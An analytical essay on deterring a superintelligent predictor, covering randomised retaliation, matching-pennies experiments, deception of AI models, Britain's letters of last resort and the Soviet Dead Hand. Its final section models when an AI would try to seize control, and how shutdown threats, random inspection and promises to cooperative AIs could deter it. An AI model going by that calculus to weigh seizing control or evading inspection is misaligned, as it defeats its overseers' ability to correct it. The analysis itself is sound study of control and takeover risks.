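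Goldstein and Salib mention systems that launch automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals with a coded signal. An attacker couldn't stop such a system by cutting it off, because the missing signal would trigger the launch. But a routine signal failure would also trigger it. If a daily signal had a one-in-a-million chance of failing each day, the chance of an accidental launch over thirty years would be about 1.1%, well above the 0.2% limit. If a missing signal led only to a random draw with a 2% chance of launch, the accident risk would fall to about 0.02%.

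### People are poor substitutes for a coin

Experiments with the game of matching pennies suggest that it is harder than it sounds for a leader to be unpredictable just by acting on impulse, without a randomizing device.

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine to play matching pennies against people. His paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, suggests that machines that adapt to changing conditions might be useful to the telephone industry. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. The machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether it had made the same choice in both. For each situation, a counter tracked whether repeating or switching had recently been the winning choice. If the machine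 had won the last two times it was in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both times, it played at random.

The last rule protected the machine from anyone who worked out how it played, because an opponent who kept beating it soon faced what amounted to random play. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. That is a small advantage, but luck would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

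Hagelbarger's colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. If its opponent had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it played at random. Shannon opens his memo, reproduced in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, by remarking that the machine is closer to Edgar Allan Poe's approach to the game than to von Neumann's. In one of Poe's stories, a boy wins by working out how his opponents think. When the Bell Labs engineers connected the two machines to play each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches of 100 rounds between the two and got nearly the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2.

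Tian and colleagues built a more modern predictor on the assumption that people reason in levels. A player at the lowest level expects the opponent to repeat their last move, a player one level up expects the opponent to reason that way, and so on. The program estimates which level someone is using and how winning or losing tends to change it. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers over 150 rounds each. The same volunteers finished about even, on average, against a computer that chose at random.

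A program can beat 90% of people without predicting their choices very accurately. If everyone were equally predictable, a program that guessed right in only 55% or 56% of rounds would win about nine matches in ten. That level of accuracy would be of little use to an attacker with a 1% threshold.

People make fairly consistent mistakes when they try to be random. One of the best known, which *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* discusses, is switching between heads and tails too often, perhaps because long runs don't look random. The mistakes also differ from person to person. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) asked 115 people for sequences of random digits. Given one pair of sequences by the same person and one pair by two different people, their method picked out the same-person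 pair 96.5% of the time from 300 digits, and people's patterns were stable over a week. An attacker might therefore learn a particular leader's habits, although recognising who wrote a sequence is easier than predicting its next digit.

Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe a basic consensus that people's attempts at randomness are predictable, but *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* reports that players of simple games behaved much like random players at the group level. It cites an argument by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu that experimenters may cause some of this predictability by asking people to "be random", and that people do better when they are trying to win. But a group can look random even when its members don't, because players who switch too often may offset those who switch too rarely.

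All these experiments involve long series of choices, which give a predictor plenty to learn from. A leader would decide only once whether to retaliate, so the experiments don't show that her decision would be predictable. They do suggest that she should toss a coin rather than rely on her own sense of randomness. If she tosses it six times after an attack and retaliates only if all six land heads, the chance of retaliation is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. That is enough to deter an attacker that accepts at most a 1% risk of it, as long as the attacker believes she would act on the result.

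### Predicting the predictor

Some philosophers have argued that a person could defeat any predictor without flipping a coin. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven imagined someone whose main aim is to falsify predictions about themselves. If the predictor announces its forecast, the person can just do something else. Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret wouldn't help if the person has the same information as the predictor and can do the same calculations, because they could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Some human choices would therefore be unpredictable in principle, even if the laws of nature fixed them.

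David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). Scriven assumed that the predictor and the person could both finish their calculations, but each has to work through everything the other will calculate. Suppose this takes each of them at least one more step than the other. If the person has time for a million steps, the predictor needs at least 1,000,001, and the person would need at least 1,000,002 to duplicate the predictor's calculation. Either can win with enough extra time, but they can't both finish, so Scriven hadn't shown that the person always wins.

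A superintelligence would have a large advantage in such a contest. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a leader, it could do more than a year's worth of thinking in the hour she had to decide. She also wouldn't know its methods or what information it had about her. The argument is more useful to a state that has a comparable AI of its own, which might be able to reproduce its rival's reasoning. Even then, the state could make its choice unpredictable with much less effort by tossing a coin.

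But an attacker can't keep its forecast completely secret if it acts on it. If it strikes only when it expects no response, striking reveals that expectation. A leader who wanted to prove it wrong could simply adopt a policy of retaliating if attacked, without reproducing any of the attacker's calculations. The attacker would correctly predict this and leave her alone. She would be safe, even though she would have lost Scriven's game because the prediction about her was right.

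### Deception with the help of AI

A target can also try to corrupt the information the attacker's model relies on. This is a theme of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), a book on AI and nuclear strategy by Edward Geist, the RAND researcher whom Lalwani cites on deception. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say a target could, for example, broadcast submarine recordings underwater, or manipulate its own missile tests so that any AI trained on observations of them would learn the wrong lessons. A leader who knew that a rival was training a model on her behaviour could similarly make her speeches and her reactions to minor incidents misleading.

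A target who disguises her intentions would usually try to look more dangerous than she is. Imagine 100 leaders, of whom 10 would retaliate and 90 wouldn't. An attacker that could tell them apart could safely strike any of the 90. If 80 of those 90 learned to imitate the 10 perfectly, the attacker would face 90 leaders it couldn't tell apart, about 11% of whom would retaliate. If it accepted at most a 1% risk of retaliation, it would attack none of them, but it could still safely strike the 10 who were bad at pretending.

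The imitation would have to fool a superintelligence, which could look for evidence the leader hadn't thought to fake. She would probably do badly unaided, but might do much better with an advanced AI that could test her performance on its own models before the rival saw it. Lalwani points out that an attacker can't be certain it has found every weapon unless it is certain it has seen through every trick. Similarly, it can't be certain it has read a leader's intentions correctly unless it is certain she hasn't deceived it.

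Winter-Levy also mentions Geist's argument that some of the problems an attacker faces may be computationally intractable, even for extremely advanced AI, though he isn't sure he would go that far. A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. One problem of this general type is finding the best plan when you can only partly observe what is going on. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that it belongs to a class of problems for which most computer scientists think no fast general method exists.

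Such proofs concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, but an attacker may need only a good approximation to an easier one. They also seem more relevant to finding hidden forces, which could be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, than to predicting whether one person will say yes or no. That prediction is difficult mainly because the attacker lacks information, and deception makes this problem worse whether or not the calculation is tractable.

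### Letters of last resort

Some states decide in advance how to respond to a nuclear attack. Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with orders to follow if such an attack has destroyed the government. The reported options include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving the decision to the commander. Nobody else is supposed to know what the letter says, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

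The letter means that an attacker can't prevent retaliation just by killing the prime minister, and because it is secret, the attacker can't be sure what it orders. That is probably enough against human adversaries. Former officials have differed widely on what they would have done. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said that he would have used the weapons if he had felt it necessary, despite terrible doubts. Denis Healey, who would have had to make the decision if Harold Wilson had been dead or incapacitated, said that he would not have retaliated. Without inside knowledge, an attacker would have had trouble justifying an estimate as low as 1% for the chance of retaliation by either man.

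A superintelligence might find the letter easier to deal with than a live decision. Brain decoders and models of a leader's state of mind are of little use before she starts to decide, but a prime minister who has written the letter has already decided. Her decision is recorded on paper and in her memory, and she made it in peacetime, when the attacker's model is most likely to be reliable. She could avoid this problem by ordering the submarine commander to toss a coin after the attack, because an attacker that read the letter would then learn only the odds.

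### Making retaliation certain

The Soviet Union instead built a system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", which Winter-Levy describes in the interview as a way to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed the Soviet leadership. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it was only partly automatic. If the leadership activated the system in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, the decision to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but decided against it.

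An attacker would therefore still have had to predict the officers, though they might have been easier to predict than a head of state. Their job was to launch if certain conditions held, and they had trained for it.

A fully automatic system would leave no human decision to predict. If an attacker knew that the system existed and would work 90% of the time, its expected payoff from attacking would be 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 99 = −89, so the high probability of a response would deter it. Schelling argues more generally that randomising to avoid being predicted is useful mainly in games of pure conflict. When the two sides also share an interest, such as avoiding nuclear war, a player often wants the other side to predict its behaviour correctly.

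A better predictor can make some targets safer. A leader who would retaliate is most at risk from an attacker that misjudges her, and a superintelligence would be less likely to make that mistake. Leaders who are bluffing would lose their protection. States would therefore have a strong incentive to make their threats real.

A commitment can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the West learned of it only after the Cold War, so it can't have done much to deter an American attack. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, said it was meant to let Soviet leaders wait if they received an ambiguous warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. A secret system might also deter a superintelligence that was able to discover it.

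However, Schelling notes that the evidence needed to convince an adversary that a commitment exists may also help it defeat the threat. For instance, showing a rival how an automatic system detects an attack might show it how to prevent detection.

The greater danger is that an automatic system launches when it shouldn't. In 1983 Petrov doubted a warning because it showed only five missiles, but a machine following a simple rule might have accepted it. A third party could also try to start a war between two states by making it look as if one had attacked the other. Goldstein and Salib think that states might adopt automatic systems anyway if they feared domination by a rival's AI. They even suggest that a weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, where no missile defence could stop it, in the hope that the effect on the climate would be unbearable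 for everyone.

Fixed rules are also easy to exploit near their limits. If a state always retaliates for ten deaths and never for nine, a rival that knows this can repeatedly kill nine people without retaliation. Schelling compares limited war to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger grows as the enemy advances. A target could combine the two approaches by committing firmly to retaliate for a major attack and attaching a rising random risk of retaliation to smaller ones, so that the attacker would have no safe limit to approach.

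### Threats and promises to an AI

Automatic responses are less dangerous when a false alarm does little harm. Humans could set an AI system to shut down whenever it tried to gain unauthorized access. If a mistaken shutdown wastes an afternoon's work, they can tolerate far more false alarms than a nuclear state can.

A threat of shutdown won't deter an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway. Schelling shows that some threats work only if they come with a promise, and this appears to be one of them. With a risk of failure added to Saklakov's model, the AI attacks whenever that risk is below about 49%.

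Suppose the humans bind themselves to a rule that cuts the risk of shutdown for a cooperative AI from 1% to 0.1% per step. Cooperation is then worth about 91 steps' reward instead of 50, while seizing control is still worth 99. The AI would gain only 8 by seizing control and would lose 91 if it failed, so the chance of failure below which it would attack drops to 8/99, or about 8%. A random inspection scheme with a 10% chance of stopping the attack would now deter the AI, even though the rule did not make the humans harder to predict.

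The AI would have to believe the promise. If it could predict its operators well, it would know whether they intended to keep their word, which would benefit honest operators. The operators would find it harder to make promises that bound their successors, or to keep a promise to an AI that later turned out to be dangerous for some other reason.
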